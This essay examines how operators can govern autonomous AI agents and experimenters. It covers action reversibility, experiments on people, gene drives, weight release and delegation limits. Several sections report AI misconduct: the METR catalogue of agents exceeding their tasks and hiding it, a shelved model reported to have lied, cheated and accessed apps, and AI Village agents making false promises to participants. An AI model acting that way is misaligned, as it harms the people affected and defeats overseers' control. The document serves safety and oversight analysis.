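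The replay shows where each policy would have paused the agent, but not how much harm those pauses would have prevented. A person might have approved the harmful action anyway, and a real pause could have changed everything the agent did next. How many pauses people can handle is a separate problem.

### Defining the classes by algebra

*Revisable by Design*, from April 2026, sorts actions algebraically, by whether they have an exact inverse. Its four classes are I for no change, R for an exact inverse, K for compensable and X for irreversible. These roughly match R0, R1, R2 and R4. The scheme has no equivalent of R3, so the utility would have to classify draining the reservoir as either compensable or irreversible.

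The letter I stands for "idempotent", which is slightly misleading. An action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, so deleting something qualifies, as Trofimov and Novikov point out. An operator needs to know whether an action changes anything, as well as whether it is safe to repeat.

The class of a past action limits how easily an agent can change course. If the action conflicts with what the user now wants, an R action only requires the agent to perform its inverse. A K action always requires compensation, and after an X action nobody can fully meet the new request. Better planning afterward can't ease these limits, but different tools could have avoided them.

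The paper summarises a task by its reversibility ratio:

ρ = (tools in class I or R) ÷ (all available tools)

This ratio counts tools, not how often the agent uses them. If each of the ten actions in the water table were a separate tool, the ratio would be 0.4, although 95 percent of the agent's daily actions are restorable. The paper infers that a run of *n* actions will include, on average, at least (1 − ρ)*n* with an unavoidable cost. For the water agent, that would be at least 120 actions a day, but the real number is 10. The inference fails when an agent uses its reversible tools much more often than the others, so an operator should calculate the ratio from expected actions.

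The researchers tested their theory by changing a language model's instructions partway through simulated tasks such as planning an event. One method went back only to the earliest action that conflicted with the new instructions. Its results scored 3.07 out of 5, about the same as the 3.17 for starting over, and it discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps instead of 11.41.

When every tool was reversible, the same method scored 3.70. It scored 3.06 when three quarters of the tools were reversible, 2.84 when half were, and 2.92 when a quarter were. The first few tools that the agent couldn't fully reverse seem to have caused most of the drop. Part of the drop has nothing to do with undoing, because an agent that knew the final instructions from the start also did worse when only a quarter of the tools were reversible. All the tools were simulated, so the results are weak evidence of how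 well compensation works with real customers or suppliers.

### Searching for a way back

Planning theory, the part of AI that studies sequences of actions, defines reversibility more strictly. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, describe a state *s* as a set of true facts and write *a*[*s*] for the state after action *a*. They call *a* "uniformly *S*-reversible" if there is one sequence of actions π such that, for every state *s* in the set *S* where *a* is possible, π is possible in *a*[*s*] and

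π[*a*[*s*]] = *s*

The sequence π is called a reverse plan, and whether one exists can depend on the choice of *S*. If the agent closes a valve that is always fully open beforehand, "open it fully" is a reverse plan. If the valve is sometimes half open, that plan won't always work, because a closed valve doesn't show its earlier position. The utility can solve this by logging the position and adding an action that restores it.

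Finding a reverse plan can be hard. Even if the plan has to be fairly short and *S* contains every possible state, deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, so there is probably no fast method that works in every case.

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, cite this definition and build a more practical check. A person first writes down how each tool's effects can be undone. Before each action that would change something, POLAR uses those entries and the current state to search for a sequence of undoing steps. It gives each step a score φ from 0 to 1:

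- An exact inverse scores *w*, the author's confidence in the entry. An action that can be undone only under some condition also scores *w* if the condition holds, and 0 if it doesn't.
- A compensating action scores *w*(1 − *l*), where *l* is the share of value lost.
- An action that uses something up for good, or sends something outside, scores 0.

The sequence as a whole scores as low as its weakest step:

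φ(π) = min φ(*u*), over all steps *u* in π

POLAR blocks the action if the score is below 0.80. With a confidence of 0.95, a compensating step that loses 10 percent scores 0.855 and passes, but one that loses 20 percent scores 0.76 and fails. Because only the weakest step counts, ten steps that each lose 10 percent also pass, even though their combined loss may be large.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six language models on simulated airline, retail and telecom customer service. Average task success was higher with POLAR than with no check in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and industry. Four of the six models did better on airline tasks, but retail results often fell. POLAR blocked 1,745 actions, 910 because it found no way to undo them completely and 833 because they had an outside effect. The second group included returns and exchanges, which customers may legitimately want even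 though they are hard to reverse.

It isn't clear that the search itself helped. In a separate airline test, the researchers kept only the exact-inverse entries. The airline tools had no exact inverses, so POLAR blocked nearly every change. Task success still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 with the full set of entries. The benefit may have come just from refusing more actions. The tests also measured task success rather than harm, and POLAR never carried out the undoing steps to see whether they worked.

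POLAR is useful to an operator mainly because it produces a specific recovery route that an engineer can inspect and try. The utility could use such a search to suggest routes for its table, but it should test each one before assigning R1.

### How labels go wrong

A tool's name or description can be misleading. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used an automated checker to compare 19,200 tool descriptions with the underlying code and found that 9.93 percent didn't match. Most of the mismatched descriptions misstated what the tool could do, often by claiming too much, but others left out side effects. In the paper's illustration, a "weather query" tool also saves the city the user asked about, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. Someone judging by the name would miss these effects and label the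 tool R0.

A command's class can also depend on its arguments, the values and options given with it. During Sufi's review, the AI suggested R0 for a tool that searches a web page because it missed the tool's option to write the results to a file. In the water network, the same pump command is R1 at one speed and R3 at another. The utility should give each command its worst class by default and lower the class only for a precisely defined range of values.

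Disclosure is easy to miss when an action's main effect is reversible. Under POLAR's instructions, the author uses the first description that fits a tool, and "has an exact inverse" comes before "sends something outside". A tool that changes a booking and also emails the customer could therefore be classified as fully reversible. Classifying each tool by its least reversible effect avoids this mistake.

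An undo can also look successful even though outsiders have already acted on the disclosed information. Trofimov and Novikov call this "phantom compensation". For example, if the water agent posts a planned pressure cut on a shared map, a factory might cancel a shift before anyone corrects the map.

Sometimes each step looks reversible but the combination isn't. *From Thinker to Society* (2026), a survey of AI agent security, describes an agent that deletes its backups and then attempts a system update that fails. Someone can replace a deleted backup while the live system still works, and can recover from a failed update while a backup exists. After both steps, there may be nothing left to restore from. In planning theory terms, the update is reversible only in states where a backup exists, and the deletion puts the system in a state where none does.

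Leaks can build up in the same way. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a private certificate, copies part of it into a note and later emails the note outside the organisation. A check of the email alone may miss the private information. Averages can also hide the problem, since one leak in 200 actions is a rate of only 0.5 percent even though private information has been disclosed.

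Model Context Protocol likewise warns that a tool's risk depends on which other tools the agent has. The utility therefore has to update its action labels when the agent's tools change. It should also give any action that removes a recovery route the class that actions relying on that route would have without it. For example, if without the log engineers would have to work out the old valve positions by hand, deleting the log should be R3, and the agent should have to ask first.

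## Experiments on people, living things and the public record

After an experiment, a water utility can return its valves to their logged positions, but it can't reset what its customers believe. People remember what they learn and act on it, organisms reproduce, and readers reuse published claims. An operator can limit these effects before the experiment starts, but afterwards it can usually only compensate for them.

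| What the experiment changes | Why nobody can restore it | What the operator can limit beforehand | How it can compensate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people know and feel | They remember | Who takes part, what they see and whether anyone deceives them | Explanation, apology, support or payment |
| What people do | They act before a correction reaches them | The size of the audience and the delay before a correction | Refunds and help with costs |
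| Living populations | They reproduce and move | Where the organisms live and whether they can breed in the wild | Further releases, insecticide |
| The public record | Readers copy it and build on it | Checks before publication, and who gets access | Corrections and direct notices to users |

### An experiment that agents designed

The AI Village is a public project that gives AI agents their own computers, internet access and a shared chat. In 2025 its organisers gave six language models two weeks to design, run and write up an experiment on people. In *Research Robots*, Tekofsky reports that the agents chose to study how much people trust an AI's recommendations.

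The agents planned 18 conditions and calculated that they needed 126 participants, but got only 39. AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment*, a timeline that an AI model summarised, adds that the survey asked for the last digit of each person's birth year. The agents meant to use this digit to assign people to conditions but never built that step, so they had no conditions to compare. The digit also has only ten possible values, so it couldn't have sorted people into 18 groups on its own.

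The failed design took a little of 39 people's time, but the agents' promises could have done more harm. In their early plans, the agents offered participants money, confidentiality and ethics approval, none of which they could provide. Because the project is public, an answer given in confidence might have become public too, and nobody could have made it private again. After the organisers stepped in, the agents dropped the promises and warned participants that anyone could read the responses.

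Other systems have run experiments that worked. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one that designed an online study of visual memory and mental rotation with 288 people. In *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), agents chose each experiment based on the results of the last. About 2,000 people took part, and some judged which of two sequences of coin flips looked more random. An error in the template for the coin-flip task left the trials in a fixed order instead of a random one. The researchers can correct the template for new participants, but they can't rerun the task with the original participants as if they had never seen the sequences.

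### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite arguments against their own opinions. They didn't tell the users or the moderators. Humans ran this experiment and said they had checked every comment for harm, but an AI agent with a forum account could run the same experiment autonomously.

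The forum's moderators told users about the experiment in April 2025 (CMV Mod Team, 2025, *META*). The AI had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. For some comments, another model had first guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their old posts so that the AI could tailor its argument.

According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the University of Zurich's ethics committee called the planned study "exceptionally challenging" and recommended that the researchers follow Reddit's rules and inform participants as much as possible. The researchers broke the forum's ban on undisclosed AI comments and informed nobody until the study ended. The moderators say the researchers also switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without going back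 to the committee. The university told 404 Media that the committee's decisions were "not legally binding" (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

Responsibility for the experiment also became unclear. The moderators say the university formally warned the principal investigator. But the university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left before the experiment began, and that the researchers were therefore responsible.

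The researchers argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the rules (quoted in Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). They had a point about disclosure, since people may well respond differently once they know an AI wrote the argument. But Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied covert persuasion with participants who knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material. They recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot that, for some of them, quietly argued against their views on universal basic income. The design is not an exact substitute, because the warning may have put some participants on guard and a chatbot isn't a forum of strangers, but it weakens the claim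 that researchers need people who don't know they are in a study.

The Zurich researchers apologised, took their draft offline and decided not to publish, but that couldn't undo the experiment. Reddit let the moderators release an archive of the comments. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) later analysed 1,532 of them in *How Far Did They Go?* and found that the AI claimed a personal identity or experience in 43 percent. The archive lets users see what happened, but it also keeps the invented stories in circulation. Sara Gilbert, a Cornell University researcher quoted by Retraction Watch, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. Telling users which old comments were fake doesn't remove that doubt about new ones.

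### Consent, debriefing and ethics review

Consent means that people agree beforehand to take part, knowing the purpose, the risks and their right to stop. In *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026), which describes another automated psychology system, participants had to read a screen covering these points, including the risk of boredom, before they could begin. In ethics review, a committee judges whether a study's value justifies its risks. Debriefing means telling participants afterwards about anything withheld from them during the study.

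Committees sometimes waive consent. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst gives four conditions for this:

- the study carries only the risks of daily life;
- no other method would answer the question;
- the knowledge is worth the loss of consent;
- researchers debrief people as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data.

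A study inside a community also needs permission from whoever looks after it, such as a school's administration or a forum's moderators. Hurst thinks the Zurich experiment probably stopped being low-risk once the AI pretended to be a trauma therapist, but admits that a committee might not have foreseen this. A committee would find it even harder to foresee such a persona with an autonomous experimenter, which may invent it after the committee has met.

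Debriefing can work well for a specific false belief. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had an AI argue for conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. Average belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. The AI then corrected its false claims in a second conversation, and belief fell to about 6 points below its starting level. Strictly speaking, this is compensation, because participants ended up more sceptical than they began. Debriefing also depends on reaching everyone affected. The Zurich researchers could have written to the people their AI had replied to, but not to everyone who had only read the comments. Without a correction, the effect can last. In a test by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot that praised social media shifted people's attitudes, and about 60 percent of the shift remained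 three weeks later.

An autonomous experimenter can display a consent form, record the answer and send the debriefing. It can't approve its own experiments, because an ethics review is only useful if someone independent does it. It can't promise payment or privacy unless its operator backs the promise. It also can't take responsibility for the result. Wehr and colleagues say that under current publishing rules this responsibility must rest with identifiable human authors.

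In the systems that worked, people supplied these parts. Wehr and colleagues got approval from an ethics committee and launched the study by hand, although their system could have launched it with a single command. Two experimenters then monitored messages from participants. Prystawski and colleagues also had ethics approval, gave their agents strict templates and had the software add a consent form to every experiment.

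An ethics committee, like a town council, has to decide before the agent has chosen its trials. If the committee reviews every trial, the agent loses much of its speed, but a broad approval can cover too much. The Zurich researchers had cited a rule that allowed group applications before the details of each study were settled, and the moderators saw "a high risk of abuse" in this. Wehr and colleagues took a middle course, in which the committee approved particular tasks and a questionnaire. The system could choose its own research questions but could use only those materials to study them. A water utility might similarly seek approval for a range of pressures and a set of notices, and return to the committee for anything else.

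The water agent might also experiment on people without anyone realizing it. If it tries two wordings of a notice to see which persuades households to save more water, it is testing the households. They never enrolled, which is one reason Zhu and Cai want affected people to have their own channels for notice, objection and remedy. The law may add conditions for tests outside the laboratory.

### Correcting a published claim

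In November 2023, the team behind the A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory in Berkeley, reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days of independent operation. The following year, Chemistry World reported on a critique that concluded none of the materials was new.

The correction appeared in January 2026, more than two years after the article. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that they meant the materials were new to the platform that predicted them, "not necessarily new to science". Their manual re-analysis of the diffraction patterns, which reveal a material's structure, confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and left four inconclusive.

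The laboratory had therefore mostly made what it reported, and the bigger error was in how the article described the results. Searching for earlier reports of each compound and checking the patterns manually would probably have caught much of this before publication. Both take time, but the A-Lab had saved a lot of time on the experiments.

A journal can correct an article on its own page but cannot correct every copy elsewhere. After the correction changed the article's title to *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, a University of Minnesota catalogue still listed it under the old title, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*.

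Another team planned in advance to limit its effect on the public record. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes how researchers submitted AI-written papers to a workshop. They told the peer reviewers that a few submissions came from an AI and let them opt out of reviewing such papers. After the review, the team withdrew all the papers, whatever the reviewers had decided. This kept the papers out of the workshop's published work, but it couldn't restore the time reviewers had spent on them.

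### Living things that spread

A gene drive copies itself from one chromosome to its partner, so nearly all of an organism's offspring inherit it, compared with about half for an ordinary gene. Researchers hope to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that carry malaria.

Let *p* be the share of gene copies in a population that carry the drive. If the drive always copies itself, doesn't harm its carriers, and the animals mate at random, the share in the next generation is:

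*p*′ = 1 − (1 − *p*)²

An ideal gene drive that starts at 1 percent of a population's gene copies makes up more than a quarter of them after five generations and more than 99 percent after nine. An ordinary harmless gene would stay at around 1 percent. Real drives are less efficient and may harm their carriers, but even a small release could change a whole population.

Containment can make early gene drive research fairly safe. *Concerning RNA-guided gene drives for the alteration of wild populations* describes two kinds of containment. Researchers can work where the species can't survive outdoors, for example by studying tropical mosquitoes in a temperate country. They can also build a drive that cuts only a DNA sequence wild animals don't have, or one that copies only some of its essential parts. If an insect then escapes, the drive shouldn't spread through the wild population. The paper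 also calls for open review before any work on drives that could spread in the wild, because other people would share the consequences.

A contained trial can't fully show what a gene drive will do in the wild, but an open trial may spread beyond the test area. *Daisy-chain gene drives for the alteration of local populations* argues that a successful test of a self-spreading drive in a large wild population would spread the drive internationally. This is an extreme case of dependent learning, in which the missing information can be obtained only by taking the irreversible step.

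The paper's proposed alternative, a daisy drive, is a chain of parts, each of which helps to copy the next. Nothing copies the first part, so it should become rarer, and the later parts should stop spreading one after another. This could allow a local test of the same molecular effects. But *Reflection on the Challenges, Accomplishments, and New Frontiers of Gene Drives*, from 2022, still describes the system as hypothetical.

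Researchers have also proposed releasing a second drive to reverse the first. *Driving down malaria transmission with engineered gene drives* explains that a reversal drive could in theory remove the original drive and then die out once it had nothing left to target. The review also describes a cage experiment in which some mosquitoes instead carried a protein that blocks the drive. Populations with only the drive collapsed after six generations, while those with the blocking protein survived. But the surviving populations still contained both the drive and the blocker, so the experiment prevented the collapse without restoring the original population.

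The European Food Safety Authority's *Adequacy and sufficiency evaluation of existing EFSA guidelines for the molecular characterisation* warns that a reversal drive may not bring back the wild genes or fully repair the ecological effects. *Considerations for first field trials of low-threshold gene drive*, from 2024, calls the ways of reversing a released drive "theoretical possibilities". An operator shouldn't rely on a proposed reversal for recovery. The release of a self-spreading drive belongs in R4 until someone has shown that a reversal works outside a cage.

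### Releasing a model's weights

Publishing a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves, has a similar problem. The weights don't copy themselves, but anyone who downloads them can copy, alter and share them. The developer can take down the download page and publish a better version, but can't make anyone delete the old one. Weights can spread even when the developer restricts access. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online.

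A developer that runs the model on its own computers can still correct it, restrict it or switch it off. The developer can start with a few users and decide about wider release later. If it plans to publish the model, it should test what the model could do after other people have changed it, because those changes may remove the original safeguards.

Permanent release also benefits outside researchers, who can study the model, and users, who can rely on it without worrying that the developer will withdraw it. If a similar model is already public, one more release may change little. The case for withholding a model is strongest when it can do something dangerous that no public model can. An autonomous experimenter should therefore never be able to publish weights without permission, even if it routinely uploads files as part of its work.

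### From a local trial to a catastrophe

A local experiment could cause large-scale harm if its effects spread, if they happen faster than anyone can respond, or if many other people depend on the system it changes.

For spread, the important number is how many new cases each case causes on average. Call it *R*. If an experiment starts with *n* cases and *R* is below 1, the expected total is:

*n* ÷ (1 − *R*)

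Ten initial cases lead to a total of 20 if *R* is 0.5, and 100 if *R* is 0.9. If *R* is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone would add nearly 1,200 new cases, and growth would continue until something changed or nobody was left to affect. A small start might still die out by chance. Keeping a trial small is a dependable safeguard only when *R* is below 1, and the experimenter may not know *R* beforehand.

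Speed matters because damage builds up until somebody notices and stops it. The water agent takes about eight actions an hour, so an engineer who checks hourly has only about eight to review. Software can act much faster. In 2012, a faulty trading program cost Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour.

When many systems depend on one service, a single change to it can harm them all at once, without spreading from one to another. If 300 water utilities used the same online service to set their chlorine doses, an experiment on that service would be an experiment on all their customers. It would also be harder to reverse, because some utilities might already have adjusted other treatments to suit the new doses.

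A catastrophe would probably need more than one of these. A fast error in an isolated industrial plant may wreck only that plant, and slow spread often gives people time to respond. But time doesn't help much if nobody can stop the spread, as might happen with a gene drive.

The evidence largely supports sceptics who say that most experiments are local and small. The AI Village agents reached 39 people, and most automated psychology trials involve a few minutes of harmless judgments. Even deliberate persuasion had little effect in the study by Velez and colleagues, where eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation. Four in ten people assigned to the covert chatbot never had a conversation that mentioned the topic.

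Velez and colleagues estimate that the covert chatbot would move support for a basic income by about 1 percentage point in a vote, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. They note that effects of this size could matter in a close election. Among ten million voters, a shift of 1 point would be 100,000 votes.

The reply also describes typical experiments, whereas the concern is about rare ones. An operator can look for the rare ones by asking whether an effect could keep growing after the agent stops. Nearly all of the water agent's 200 daily actions could not have such an effect, but stocking a reservoir with a new species of fish to control algae could, even if the agent began with only a dozen fish.

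## Deciding what the system may choose for itself

The water agent can stock a reservoir with fish only if the utility gives it a way to order them. Much of the harm an autonomous experimenter could do depends on what its operator lets it choose, so the operator has to decide which choices to hand over.

### What an operator can delegate

For the water network, the division might look like this.

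| Choice | What the utility fixes | What the agent may choose |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Less leakage and cheaper pumping, with enough pressure at every tap | Which district to work on next |
| Measure of success | Night-time flow, energy use and pressure at the highest taps | Which nights to compare |
| Methods | Pump speeds and valve positions within their usual ranges | Which settings to try |
| Budget | At most 190 setting changes a day | How to spread them out |
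| Places and times | No trials near the hospital or during a fire | The order and timing of other trials |
| Right to change any of these | All changes | Nothing, though it may ask |

The measure of success needs as much care as the goal. If the utility wants less leakage but scores the agent only on how little water enters a district at night, the agent can score well by lowering the pressure until upstairs taps run dry. All the other rows depend on the last one, because a budget doesn't limit an agent that can raise it.

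### The Toronto laboratory agent

The chemistry agent that Aspuru-Guzik presented in November 2026 is an example of such a division. Chemists in Toronto wanted to know which oxidant best turns a simple compound, p-toluidine, into a dye. The agent proposed a set of reactions, and chemists reviewed them. People then prepared 24 reactions and four controls by hand in the 28 wells of a plastic plate. The agent's main job was to measure the wells with an instrument that separates a mixture and identifies its parts by mass. Each measurement, or injection, uses a tiny amount of one sample.

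Before a campaign, an expert states the requirements and the agent drafts the limits: the objective, the measure of success, the instrument method, the injection volume, the maximum number of injections and the permitted wells. The expert approves these once and separately switches on the agent's power to act. After that, the agent picks each measurement without further approval. It has no direct access to the instrument. Software on the laboratory's server checks each request, and software on the instrument's computer checks it again. The agent can't approve a campaign, add wells, delete records or edit the log of its own actions.

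The campaign used 20 injections. The laboratory made another 12 outside the campaign, 11 of them before the expert approved the limits. The longest stretch without a message from the researcher was 8 hours 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results.

Of the agent's 465 tool calls in the main project room, the software refused or deferred 12.

| Reason | Requests |
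|---|---|
| The researcher had not yet switched on the agent's power to act | 1 |
| The campaign already existed | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The agent had repeated an identical request | 3 |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
| The instrument's queue was full | 1 |

Nine of these refusals only prevented collisions and waste. The other three were about what the agent was allowed to do. In one, the agent tried to make an injection too early and, after the refusal, posted its request for the researcher to consider. In the other two, it tried to start a campaign that already existed, which would have created a second set of limits for the same experiment. The checks handled ordinary mistakes, but the campaign didn't test them against an agent that kept trying to get past them.

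The agent's ranking of the oxidants also matched the ranking from a scripted analysis of the same measurements in the instrument maker's software. Both put potassium permanganate far ahead and chose the same best well. The next three oxidants reached only about 7 to 8 percent of that well's result in either analysis, too close together to rank. Three chemists agreed with the agent's identification of the product, and a reference sample later confirmed it. This is good evidence that the agent read the data correctly, but weaker evidence about the oxidants themselves, because the chemists tested each condition in only one well.

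The measure of success also mattered, because some oxidants used up nearly all the starting material but made little dye. An agent scored on how much material had reacted would have recommended the wrong oxidants.

### How limits shape the search, and who can move them

The Toronto team later replayed the stored measurements to the agent, which ran on the language model Claude Opus 5, and gave it budgets of 1 to 28 injections. Every run with a budget of eight or more found the best well, typically at about the seventh injection. A random order would take 14.5 injections on average, though that is an easy standard to beat. In the single run with a budget of 28, enough for the whole plate, the agent worked through the wells in sequence and reached the best one only at its 21st injection. If that pattern holds, the budget affects how an agent searches as well as how much. A utility that allows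 far more trials than it needs might get a slow sweep of every setting instead of a quick answer.

The campaign also exposed a flaw in the interface, which had no way to amend an approved campaign. About 20 minutes after approving this one, the researcher asked the agent to measure every well and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The new limit was therefore entered directly into the campaign record, outside the approval process.

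Nothing went wrong as a result. The researcher wanted the change, and the campaign ended at 20 injections anyway. But the software checks each request against whatever limit is in the record, so it would also enforce a limit nobody had approved. In a water network, the same gap could let a tired engineer widen the pressure range by editing a file, without the knowledge of anyone who approved the original range. An operator needs a proper way to amend limits, with a new approval and a record of the old limit, and should block all other changes to them. Otherwise people will bypass the process whenever it is inconvenient, often for good reasons.

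The Toronto result covers one plate, one instrument and one campaign. The software checks whether a request is permitted, but not whether the chemistry is hazardous. Nobody used the emergency stop during the campaign. A mistaken injection wastes only a droplet and some instrument time, so the result doesn't show that one approval would be enough for an agent that could drain a reservoir.

### Systems that set their own goals

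The Toronto agent chose its measurements but not its objective. Some researchers want systems that also choose their objectives, which they call "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "goal". Johnson and Naimi (2026), in *When Agent Governance Helps*, describe an autotelic agent as one that "generates, scores, and pursues its own bounded goals". They trace the idea to the psychology of activities people do for their own sake, and its computational form to Colas and colleagues (2022).

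In that form, the agent picks a goal, tries to reach it, scores the attempt and uses the score to pick another. It needs some internal reward to tell it which goals are worth trying. One common choice is learning progress, the change in the agent's success rate *s* at a goal *g*:

progress(*g*) = |*s*(*g*, recent attempts) − *s*(*g*, earlier attempts)|

Suppose the water agent tries to hold one district's pressure steady with a single pump, and its success rate rises from 20 to 60 percent. The progress is 0.4, so the agent keeps practising. A goal it always or never reaches scores 0, so the agent drops it. The agent therefore works on problems that are neither trivial nor hopeless, without anyone having to list them. Another common reward is novelty, which is higher the less a result resembles anything the agent has seen before.

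Open-ended AI systems are meant to keep producing new things indefinitely. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman described a tension between control and creativity in such systems in 2020. Sheth and colleagues argued in 2025 that the systems' constant change makes them hard to predict and keep aligned with human aims.

Novelty-seeking conflicts with prior approval because people can approve only what they can foresee, at least in outline. The reward for novelty is highest for results unlike earlier ones, which the approver often didn't foresee. An approver who tries to foresee everything soon runs out of time, since even ten valves with five positions each have 5^10, or nearly 10 million, combinations.

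Limits on actions can ease the conflict, but an operator has to set them more strictly for a novelty-seeking agent. An agent that only has to maintain good pressure may stay near the middle of its permitted range. A novelty-seeking agent will run out of new settings there and move towards the edges, then try unusual combinations of extreme settings. The utility must therefore accept every combination inside the limits, including ones that no engineer would choose. If it can't, it should narrow the ranges or limit how many settings can be far from normal at once.

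An operator can also sort goals by subject. Johnson and Naimi propose a framework, drawn from 321 sources, with fourteen types of goal. It automatically sends two of them, security and governance, to a human. By default it also leaves nine kinds of decision to people, including those about privacy, legal matters and commitments to customers. The water agent could then set itself the goal of finding a leak, but not of persuading customers to use less water. Sorting by subject is less reliable than limiting actions, because a system can pursue a harmless goal by harmful means.

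### Whether written rules help

Johnson and Naimi tested part of their framework by writing an operating procedure of about 5,200 characters and placing it before each task in a benchmark of simulated healthcare administration. The tasks included preparing a request for an insurer to approve a treatment. The test fully covered 8 of the framework's 26 components and partly covered 4. It had no human approval step, and the benchmark supplied the tasks, so the test can't show how well the framework controls agents that invent their own.

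The procedure helped some models and hurt others. With Claude Opus 4.8, success on the insurance requests rose from 24 to 40 percent. With Qwen3.6, a smaller model, success across two kinds of task fell from 2 in 20 to 1 in 20. A single sentence telling Qwen3.6 to check that each change had been saved raised its success rate to 4 in 20. These counts are so small that the differences could be due to chance.

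Johnson and Naimi argue that a long procedure takes up some of the limited capacity a weaker model needs for the task. That fits the results for Qwen3.6, but it can't be the full explanation, because the same procedure both helped and hurt Gemini 3.1 Pro. It raised that model's success on the insurance requests from 12 to 32 percent but lowered its average score on another kind of task by about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

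Opus 4.8 succeeded more often with more specific instructions. Johnson and Naimi described what a complete result should contain in each case, without using the benchmark's hidden answers, and the model succeeded on 68 percent of the insurance requests. When they removed the case details but kept the general advice, it succeeded on 48 percent. They had refined the details using failures on the same 25 tasks, so the success rate on new tasks may be lower than 68 percent.

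In their original procedure, Johnson and Naimi told the agent to bring each case to its correct final status, and one model kept submitting requests that it should have held back. Giving it permission to override the recommendation to submit made no difference. But when they listed refusing, asking for more information and passing the case to a human as equally complete outcomes, the model fully solved one of the most persistently difficult tasks. The utility could similarly tell its agent that stopping to ask counts as completing the task.

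All these tests measured whether agents completed their tasks, not whether they stayed within limits. A rule in the instructions works only if the model follows it, but the Toronto software blocks a forbidden request whatever the model does. An operator can use written instructions to improve the agent's judgement, but should put the limits in software that the agent can't change.

### Whether models keep to their limits

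METR, an organisation that tests AI models, keeps a catalogue called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which it began for a report on February and March 2026. The catalogue lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). In 25 cases the agent both overreached and tried to avoid detection. In five cases it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look.

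The catalogue shows that overreach happens, but not how often. It doesn't count the times agents behaved properly, and its contents depend heavily on who publishes incidents. METR took 18 incidents from its own capability tests, 24 from public documents and 2 from companies that reported anonymously. Of the 24 public ones, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its models, which may mean only that Anthropic discloses more. METR also found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests but listed only the ones it thought most interesting. But it excluded tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the incidents didn't come from deliberate traps.

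METR found no case in which an agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased evidence from its logs, and concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents. But an agent that hid all evidence of its actions would probably not be in the catalogue, and METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report. An engineer who reads the log the next morning is also too late to stop a discharge to the river.

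More recently, OpenAI planned to release a model named GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the company dropped the release after researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the original request without checking back.

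Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model was also meant to be much better at working without human help. A model can evidently become better at long unattended tasks without becoming better at staying within their limits. If the utility's supplier replaces the model, the written limits stay the same but the agent may test them differently. The utility should therefore treat a new model as a change to the campaign that needs fresh approval, even if the supplier calls it an upgrade.

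### The dispute over full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that risks to people rise as users hand over control. They describe five levels of agent. At the fourth, humans decide which functions exist, and the system decides which to use, when and how. They oppose developing the fifth level, which consists of systems "capable of writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints".

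The part of that definition about constraints matters most. The Toronto agent can write and run Python code, but only in an isolated environment with no direct access to the instrument. It would count as fully autonomous under the description of the fifth level, but not under the full definition. It seems better to judge autonomy by what the code can access than by whether the agent wrote it.

Mitchell and colleagues claim that risk rises with autonomy, based on a review of research and product descriptions rather than measurements of harm at each level of autonomy. The claim is plausible, since a system with more freedom has more ways to go wrong, but risk also depends on which actions are available. Letting the Toronto agent choose the order of its measurements added little danger, while a simple timer with no autonomy could do great damage by opening a river outlet.

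Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching North America. People found the error by comparing separate warning systems. The example strongly supports requiring an independent human check before an irreversible action, but it gives much less reason to have a person approve each of the water agent's 190 restorable changes.

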